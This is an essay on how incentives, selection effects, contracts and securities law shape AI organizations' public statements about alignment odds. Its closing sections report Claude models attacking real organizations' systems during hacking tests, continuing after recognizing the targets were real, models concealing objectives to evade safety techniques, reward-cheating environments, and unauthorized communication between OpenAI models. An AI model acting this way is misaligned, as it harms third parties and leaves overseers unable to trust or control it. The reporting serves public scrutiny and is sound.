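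Part of the explanation is that MIRI has changed what it asks donors to fund. It now spends much of its effort on public communication and on arguing for an international halt to superintelligence development. A low chance of solving alignment in time strengthens the case for a halt. The probability that matters to donors is the chance of governments agreeing to stop, which MIRI treats as difficult but possible.

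The size of the danger can also make up for long odds. Suppose catastrophe is certain without a solution and impossible with one, and that a unit of effort adds about p(1 − p) to a chance of success p. At a 2% chance of success, one more unit lowers p(doom) by about 0.02. An organization with a 50% chance of removing an 8-point risk offers the same reduction, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08 is also 0.02. A donor who accepts MIRI's view of the stakes can support it without being irrational or sentimental.

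A nonprofit of MIRI's size doesn't need to persuade the average donor. It needs a few rich donors who already agree with it, and a more hopeful message might lead them to stop giving. A single curve relating optimism to funding may therefore not fit every organization. The incentive to sound moderately hopeful should be strongest for organizations that apply to large, general-purpose grantmakers, and much weaker for those that depend on committed supporters. But MIRI's donors still want their money to accomplish something, so even MIRI has a reason not to tell them that nothing can be done.

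## Recruiting, and who chooses to join

AI safety organizations may now find researchers harder to find than donors. Leaders of the field who met in February 2026 at the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference, broadly agreed in their memos that a shortage of talent, not funding, was holding the field back. An organization in that position has reason to word its public statements to appeal to the people it wants to hire. Like donors, recruits want a problem that matters and some prospect of solving it. But recruits are risking years of their careers, so a forecast of near-certain failure may discourage them more than it does donors.

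Recruiting can distort what the public hears in two ways. An organization may say hopeful things to attract applicants. Its staff may also be mostly people who were hopeful before they applied, and they will sound hopeful even if they all say exactly what they believe.

### OpenAI's openness and the Sutskever email

The best-documented case of a public position chosen partly for hiring comes from OpenAI's founding. OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research, and it was competing with DeepMind and others for a small number of scientists. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In November 2015, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the launch announcement mostly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want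 to hire". Two weeks later Musk, also a co-founder, wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent".

On 2 January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied that the worry applied to a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing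 everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

The email shows that hiring was one reason for OpenAI's public stance, and that at least two founders expected the company to become less open. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic", which is more than the email supports, because Sutskever gave one reason for sharing everything and didn't rule out others. The founders also weren't planning to hide their reservations. In March 2016, when a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The draft left out the hiring motive, which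 makes it a mild case of selective emphasis.

The email contains no estimate of anyone's chance of making AI safe, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI exaggerated that chance. The closest example in the archive is a funding figure that the founders chose partly to make OpenAI look more likely to keep up with Google. Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover any shortfall. OpenAI launched with the larger figure. In a post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

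The evidence is thinner for alignment itself. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its four-year Superalignment deadline also invited machine-learning researchers to apply. An ambitious deadline can attract applicants, so the company would have had reason to set one whether or not it thought the deadline realistic. The deadline is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI believed, though it may have been sincere.

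### How selection raises an honest average

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success. Many researchers estimate that chance independently, and they are as likely to guess too high as too low. If only the most hopeful tenth join the organization pursuing the agenda, its staff will overestimate the chance of success.

Percentages are awkward for this calculation, because an error of ten points is small at 50% and impossible to make downwards at 5%. Log-odds avoid the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

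log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance about +2.2, and a 10% chance about −2.2. The log-odds scale has no minimum or maximum, so errors can spread evenly in both directions.

If researchers' estimates, expressed in log-odds, follow a bell curve centred on −2.197 (a probability of 10%) with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of researchers will give answers between 4% and 23%. This is a fair amount of disagreement, but not extraordinary for a question nobody knows how to answer.

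On any bell curve, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. Here that is a log-odds of about −0.92, or 29%, so nobody joins who gives the agenda less than a 29% chance. The average member of the top tenth is 1.755 standard deviations above the centre. The joiners' average is therefore

−2.197 + 1.755 = −0.442.

Exponentiating this gives odds of e^(−0.442) = 0.643, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.643 / 1.643 = 39%. The typical joiner thinks the agenda is almost four times as likely to succeed as it is. Nobody has lied or made a reasoning error that a colleague could have pointed out. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil field is usually someone who overestimated how much oil it holds.

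The result depends on how strict the selection is and how much researchers disagree.

| Who joins | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | Typical joiner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Most hopeful half | 1 | 20% |
| Most hopeful tenth | 0.5 | 21% |
| Most hopeful tenth | 1 | 39% |
| Most hopeful tenth | 1.35 | 54% |
| Most hopeful hundredth | 1 | 61% |
| Least hopeful tenth | 1 | 2% |

The spread of 1.35 comes from a survey that asked a different question. Before the February 2026 summit, its organizers asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 if the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds. If researchers disagree as much about agendas as they do about catastrophe, 39% may understate the effect of such strict selection.

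But in the model, hope alone determines who joins, whereas people also choose employers for the salary, the city, the colleagues and the computing power. If hope has a correlation of only 0.3 with whatever determines who joins, the shift shrinks from 1.755 to about 0.53 and the typical joiner's estimate is 16%. Some people join for reasons that don't require much hope. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in posts quoted by TechSpot that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly". Someone with that view might join despite thinking alignment will probably fail, because they think failure is more likely if others do the work.

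Selection does the most damage when a reader combines several organizations' estimates, because modest overestimates can add up to near-certainty. Imagine ten agendas, each with a 10% chance of success and each staffed by the tenth of people most hopeful about it. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A reader who asks each team about its own agenda, because that team knows the work best, would get estimates of 39% each, which together imply a chance of more than 99%. Real agendas are unlikely to be independent because they share many assumptions, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

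### If the people who join know more

Joiners could be hopeful because they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, rather than only because of random error, as assumed so far. For example, a researcher who has watched an unpublished experiment succeed has good reason both to give a higher estimate and to take the job.

Suppose outsiders no longer know the true chance, only that the field's average estimate is 10% and the joiners' is 39%. If the whole difference comes from evidence that the joiners have and others lack, a reader should accept the joiners' estimate. If half of it does, the supported estimate is about 21%, halfway between the two on the log-odds scale. If a quarter does, the supported estimate is about 15%. The reader then has to guess that share, which is hard from outside, although an organization can help by publishing the experiments.

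The public can also get a one-sided view of real evidence. Researchers who privately tried an approach and found that it worked are more likely to join an organization pursuing it than those who found that it didn't. The staff then have real evidence for the approach, while most of the evidence against it is held by people who went to work on something else.

People also learn more after they join. If they joined because random error had made their estimates too high, what they learn should on average bring those estimates back down towards 10%. An organization could test this by asking new employees for their estimates and asking again two years later. A fall would suggest that selection had inflated the first estimates. Steady or rising estimates would be harder to interpret, since they could come from good results, disappointed employees leaving, or motivated reasoning after joining.

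### Two surveys of safety researchers

Two surveys from 2020 and 2021 give a rough idea of how much views vary between organizations, though their questions were about catastrophe rather than the chance that alignment will succeed.

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. The recipients worked independently or at about a dozen organizations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 75 who replied (56%) gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe, and a mean of 23%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, including through deliberate misuse of AI. The survey was mainly about which kinds of catastrophe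 were most likely, and respondents' median confidence in those answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a shorter survey in May 2021 and published it as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on to people working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. About 117 people received it and 44 (38%) replied. One question asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The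 median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

The answers varied by employer. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, the median was 70% among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those at OpenAI. Only five respondents named MIRI, so that group's exact median means little, but the gap is large.

Sorting alone could produce a gap of that size. In log-odds, 70% and 26% are about 1.9 apart. If researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the same gap would appear if the gloomiest two-fifths worked for one employer and the most hopeful two-fifths for another. That is much milder sorting than in the top-tenth example. This doesn't prove that sorting is the cause. MIRI's researchers might have better arguments or have persuaded one another, and a survey taken once can't separate these explanations.

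The people who didn't answer are a bigger problem for Bensinger's survey. About 73 of the 117 recipients, more than half, didn't reply, so the median for the whole group could in principle be anywhere. Bensinger made some useful checks. People who received the survey late replied at nearly the same rate as people who received it early, and MIRI staff were only slightly overrepresented, at about 15% of recipients and 19% of respondents who named an employer. But nobody named DeepMind as their employer, and 17 of the 44 respondents named none. Respondents with high estimates of risk also left more comments, which may mean that worried people were more willing to spend time on the survey.

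Even insiders were poor judges of the field's opinion. In 2017 Bensinger predicted, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. A forecaster whose own answer to that question was about 4% guessed that the median would be 6%, but it was 20%. Both erred toward their own views, as one would expect if people judge a field mainly by the colleagues they talk to.

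### Why the two medians differ

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about misuse as well as AI going against its deployers' intentions, so their survey should have produced a higher estimate than Bensinger's. Instead, their median was 10% and Bensinger's was 30%, though the two surveys were only nine months apart.

The number of MIRI respondents explains part of the difference. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI. But when Bensinger left out MIRI staff and everyone who hadn't named an employer, the median was still 26%.

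The wording probably mattered too. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds milder than an existential catastrophe, which some people may have taken to mean extinction despite the definition. Several of Bensinger's respondents struggled with his phrasing. One answered 50% but added that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Differences in interpretation that large could explain most of the puzzle.

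The 2020 survey also offered a list of percentages to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let people enter their own number, suggested that such a list makes low answers look normal. His own survey could have raised the answers, since respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. The samples were also small, so chance may explain part of the difference between the surveys.

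This evidence doesn't show which median is closer to what safety researchers believed at the time. Two competent surveys of overlapping groups, conducted within a year of each other, produced medians that differed by a factor of three, even though no one yet had a reason to mislead the public. That difference suggests that a single survey is limited evidence of what researchers believe.

### Newer surveys of staff

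A current version of Bensinger's survey, asking employees at each AI company to estimate the chance of success, would be very useful, but there doesn't seem to be a public one. The 2025 and 2026 surveys are similar to this in different ways.

The poll before the February 2026 summit is the most similar. Its 59 published estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The organizers said the attendees were self-selected and probably included many people who had already concluded that the risks deserve their full attention. One critic argued that the guest list also favoured one circle within the field, and that the reading sent out beforehand promoted some of that circle's priorities. The organizers accepted some of this but thought many people had answered before doing the reading.

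Anthropic has surveyed its staff on a different subject. It had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluation of the company's February 2026 risk report. Asking these employees made sense because they knew the model well. But they had all chosen to work at Anthropic, so even if they answered honestly, a selection effect could have influenced an official finding about risk.

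Petitions count the people who support a request, but don't measure how likely they think alignment is to succeed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 many employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary. Employees could sign because they thought alignment was going badly, or because they wanted a precaution in case it did. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is also a view about policy. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed asking employees of the leading companies whether they would sign a conditional pledge to stop work. Their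 answers would measure what they are willing to do, not how likely they think success is.

Surveys of AI researchers in general show how unusual the safety field is. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the University College London study with the open question about people's worries, also had respondents weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits and 9% saw more risks. The survey ran in summer 2024, before AI models that reason at length became common. According to Responsible AI UK, the share who named existential risk as a worry, 3% overall, was about the same in universities as in industry. So working for a company doesn't by itself seem to go with more or less concern. The sorting that matters probably happens between particular organizations, and "industry" in such a survey includes thousands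 of people who have never worked at a leading AI company.

### Who leaves

Departures also change the sample after hiring. Suppose half of a team of 100 give their agenda a 60% chance of success and the other half give it 20%, for an average of 40%. If 30 of the less hopeful members and five of the more hopeful ones leave, the average among the remaining 65 rises to 48%. An outsider who surveyed the team before and after might report growing optimism, even though no one had changed their estimate.

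Something like this may be happening at AI companies. Fortune (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have had prominent resignations over safety in recent years. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, later agreed publicly with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Early in 2026, Axios described most people at the AI companies as still "bullish" about steering the technology without serious damage to society. If worried employees leave more often than others, that majority would grow even without good news.

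But many worried people stay. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger holds a similar view and still works at Anthropic. Optimists leave too, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did when he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and they have less reason to announce it. Headlines therefore probably exaggerate how much departures reduce the share of pessimists at companies. A company could measure the effect by comparing the estimates of people who leave with those of people who stay. Bensinger took a step towards this by writing to people who had recently left OpenAI, but he published no separate results for them.

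### Pessimists in pessimistic organizations

Selection can also make estimates too low. If the least hopeful tenth of researchers gathered in one organization, its typical member would give the agenda about a 2% chance when the true figure was 10%. This error is as large in log-odds as the one that produced 39%, but much smaller in percentage points, so a reader may not notice it.

MIRI is the obvious place to look for self-selection. A researcher who expects the companies' methods to work has little reason to join an organization that campaigns for a halt, and someone who expects them to fail may find working at an AI company hard to justify. The high estimates of risk from MIRI's staff in 2021 fit this pattern, but they would also fit if MIRI were right.

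People who think AI poses little danger rarely go into alignment research, and neither do people who think research can't help. Those who do join should therefore tend to overestimate both the danger and the good their work can do. There is a hint of the second belief in the 2020 survey. Respondents' median estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 25% when they imagined that AI safety and governance received no further investment or work from people sympathetic to effective altruism and related movements, a group that probably included many of the respondents. The medians imply that the respondents' own circle was preventing more than half of the danger, though the means rose less, from 23% to 32%.

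In the same survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for one scenario since their first year of work, which suggests that people's views soften once they are in the field. In that scenario, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made famous, a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world. We would expect estimates to fall in this way if the scenario had attracted people who overestimated it and then learned more. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett mention another possibility, that respondents had come to think other catastrophes would happen first.

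Averaging estimates from a hopeful company and a gloomy nonprofit can reduce these biases when the question is whether a particular agenda will work, if the two organizations lean in opposite directions by similar amounts. Averaging does little to correct estimates of how large the danger is, because both organizations recruit largely from people who already took the danger seriously, and researchers who never took it seriously work for neither.

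## How companies control what is said

An organization can influence which of its staff's views reach the public and how they are worded. Press officers and lawyers edit its announcements, and contracts can limit what employees say even after they leave.

### Drafts and disclaimers

Researchers or policy staff usually draft a company's official statements about safety. Press officers then rework the draft for its likely readers, lawyers look for sentences that could be quoted in court, and an executive approves the final version. Companies seldom publish these procedures. Many of the changes are harmless or make the statement more accurate, but a lawyer who approves a damaging sentence may be blamed for it later, while hardly anyone complains about a vague one. So a cautious reviewer would probably cut an explicit probability of success, whether it was high or low.

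Reviewers can also change a paper's tone. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics. A senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper, but also said they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and become more reluctant to release any that made its Gemini models look bad. If a company publishes good results promptly and bad ones late or never, its published record will look better than its research as a whole, even if every paper is accurate.

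Sometimes a company also controls what outside reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluator METR, disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low, so at least some criticism was published. But readers can't tell whether the reviewers softened anything in advance because they knew about the veto. METR expects different terms in future.

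Employees who speak for themselves usually add that the views are their own. This "personal capacity" disclaimer means that the company has not endorsed the estimate, but the writer still has duties of confidentiality and may own shares in the company. Semafor's spoof prospectus warns that staff might quit if the company stopped them from frightening everyone on social media. There is some truth in this, because a company that recruits worried people may lose them if it tries to silence them. The disclaimer also helps the company. When Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%, Anthropic could take some credit for tolerating candour without having to defend the number.

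### Contracts that kept people quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he was prepared to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

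Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published details of company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and carried Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released people from existing non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual.

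Terms like these distort the public record in one direction, because they forbid criticism but allow praise. Suppose twenty people leave a company, ten of them with serious worries, and eight of those ten sign the agreement. The public hears from two critics and may conclude that only a tenth of those who left were worried, when half were. If the agreement is secret, readers don't know to correct for it.

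Anthropic had used such clauses too. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that the company had asked employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and the company had begun removing the terms that June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before DeepMind, replied that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to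 mention it.

In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, to commit that any future non-disparagement clause would let staff raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause existed. Anthropic's terms were therefore milder than OpenAI's, but both companies changed their terms around the time outsiders found out about them. Former employees' silence before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

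### What California's law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal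 channel for reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or over the problem. It doesn't cover what they tell a newspaper. A researcher may privately give alignment a 20% chance of success while their employer's announcements suggest 80%, yet have no specific danger to report.

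Another clause of SB 53 addresses that researcher's complaint more directly. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would protect most sincere optimism, including optimism strongly influenced by motivated reasoning.

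### The rules for a first sale of shares

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time has to follow much stricter rules, mostly under the Securities Act of 1933, and these affect what it says well before the sale.

US law forbids a company to offer shares until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. A company that wants to announce its plans can publish a bare notice under Rule 135, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June. Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the price or number of shares. After the company files, executives can talk to investors, but the law still restricts written promotion outside the prospectus, the document that describes the offering. When Playboy published an interview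 with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering, Google dealt with the problem by adding the interview to its prospectus.

Companies can still debate AI safety under these limits. In October 2026, Dario Amodei replied at length on social media to a critic of Anthropic's record. But a regulator could see an optimistic forecast about alignment as promotion, so lawyers have reason to discourage such forecasts during these months. If executives sound less hopeful, outsiders might think they have changed their minds when they are following legal advice.

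SEC rules also require the prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A very large harm can therefore be material even if it is unlikely.

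Section 11 of the Act then lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The main anti-fraud rule for companies' other statements is less strict. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use it to sue over an omission unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

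A 1995 law created a safe harbour that shields companies already on the stock market from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, for instance when suitable warnings accompany them. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it would not cover Anthropic's first sale of shares. Courts may still excuse a failed forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". This gives a company going public one more reason to make its warnings long and detailed.

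### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Its cover carries the standard notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Risks take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). SEC rules call for a concise discussion of them and require a separate summary if the discussion exceeds 15 pages.

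ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence that attracted the most attention. In it, Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to apply appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic does not say in that sentence whether it shares these concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

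In more specific passages, Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. According to ABC News, the company concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Companies have a legal reason to say "have been", because courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened.

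Jan Leike's optimism in January relied heavily on automated audits. Nine months later his employer, Anthropic, warned investors in its filing that such measurements might become less trustworthy. The warning probably reflects more than legal caution, since Anthropic's researchers had written in September that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remained difficult. The filing contains no estimate of how likely a decline is, or how bad it would be.

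### Why it lists so many hazards and no odds

Suppose that omitting a hazard would cost a company $500 million in lawsuits if the hazard struck, and that a paragraph about it costs $50,000 in legal fees and lost enthusiasm among investors. Including the paragraph is worthwhile if the chance of the hazard is above

50,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. A hazard with a 30% chance and one with a 0.02% chance would both get a paragraph, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which was which. The figures are invented, but as long as omission costs far more than inclusion, an appearance on the list reveals very little about probability.

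This reasoning works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. More likely, the prospectus mentions extinction because Anthropic's leaders had already discussed it in public. If it had left out a danger that Amodei describes in interviews, a plaintiff's lawyer could have pointed to the discrepancy after a lesser disaster. The sentence about existential risk is therefore poor independent confirmation of Amodei's view, since the company would have needed something like it whether or not the prospectus's drafters agreed with him.

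The rules don't require companies to give probabilities, and volunteering one creates extra risk. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company doesn't hold the opinion, or if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. If Anthropic had stated a 15% chance of catastrophe, lawyers could later search its messages for employees who had said 5% or 40%. SEC staff also routinely ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors, so a company can't use that section to explain why it is hopeful. Anthropic puts its hopeful material elsewhere in the document, where it describes what AI could do for science and medicine.

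A prospectus can also list many risks and still have large gaps, because disclosure law is meant to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing covers harms to the extent that they might cost the company money. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. However, Anthropic also describes the dangers of AI in risk reports every few months and in an assessment of each model it releases.

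Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar warning about the company's positions on safety. Before the filing, the commentary site The State of AI had called existential risk "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and suggested that this would change once directors and officers had to sign a document about it. That seems half right, because Anthropic did repeat its warning about existential risk where it was legally answerable for it, but in a form that committed it to very little. The title of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that lawyers for other AI companies may well copy the approach.

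The prospectus is a useful supplement for someone who has mostly read a company's hopeful posts. It describes specific ways alignment could fail and acknowledges that some safeguards have already failed. But readers can't tell from it how far to lower their estimate of success, because the lawyers would have had reason to include nearly all of it at almost any level of risk.

### How Anthropic described its incidents

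Companies have more freedom when they describe a failure, because they choose which cause to put first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, a week after the company started reviewing its records. Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test.

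The same post contained enough evidence that a careful reader could have disagreed with Anthropic's summary. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information. Anthropic's reply, dated 24 August, described the incidents as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz quotes this passage from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One week after that reply, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues",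 which were motivated reasoning by the model and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. TechSpot reports that the company also suspected flawed training environments. A review in April had flagged problems, such as broken tasks and ways to earn a reward by cheating, in more than 10% of those in use.

On 9 September Anthropic reported that its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with added clues that the internet was real, and that the model still took offensive actions until the evidence became unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the company should not have made "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. They also disclosed a fourth incident, which their first search had missed. A week earlier, Casar (2026) had complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

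The sentence in the letter to Congress may still be literally true. Even in September, Anthropic reported no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise. But a model can pursue an assigned goal recklessly, and that counts as a failure under the definition of alignment used here, because neither Anthropic nor its partner intended attacks on real companies. The letter denied misaligned *goals* and left readers to infer that the models had behaved acceptably, which looks more like selective emphasis than lying.

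Anthropic says of its July account that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and that its analysis was still preliminary. That is a reasonable defence of a post written within a week. It is a weaker defence of the letter, which came almost a month later and, according to Casar, mentioned follow-up experiments but gave little information about their results. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, publicly called the letter's account a mistake that did not reflect the company's best understanding. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. He argued that Anthropic should be judged on its whole record, including commercially costly steps such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for state regulation.

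The gentlest description appeared in the letter to those with the power to regulate the company, and the harshest appeared in a technical report. One would expect this pattern if lobbying concerns had shaped the letter. But the harshest description also came last, after the most research, so timing could explain much of the difference.

### How OpenAI described its own

OpenAI had to account for a larger break-in, at the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Rep. Greg Casar, OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August and acknowledged that an internal team had noticed unauthorized communication between models in late May but had not escalated it. The company also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) called both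 companies' replies insufficient and criticized them for withholding the logs. Casar also wanted OpenAI to say what had happened to the credentials and data that the models took.

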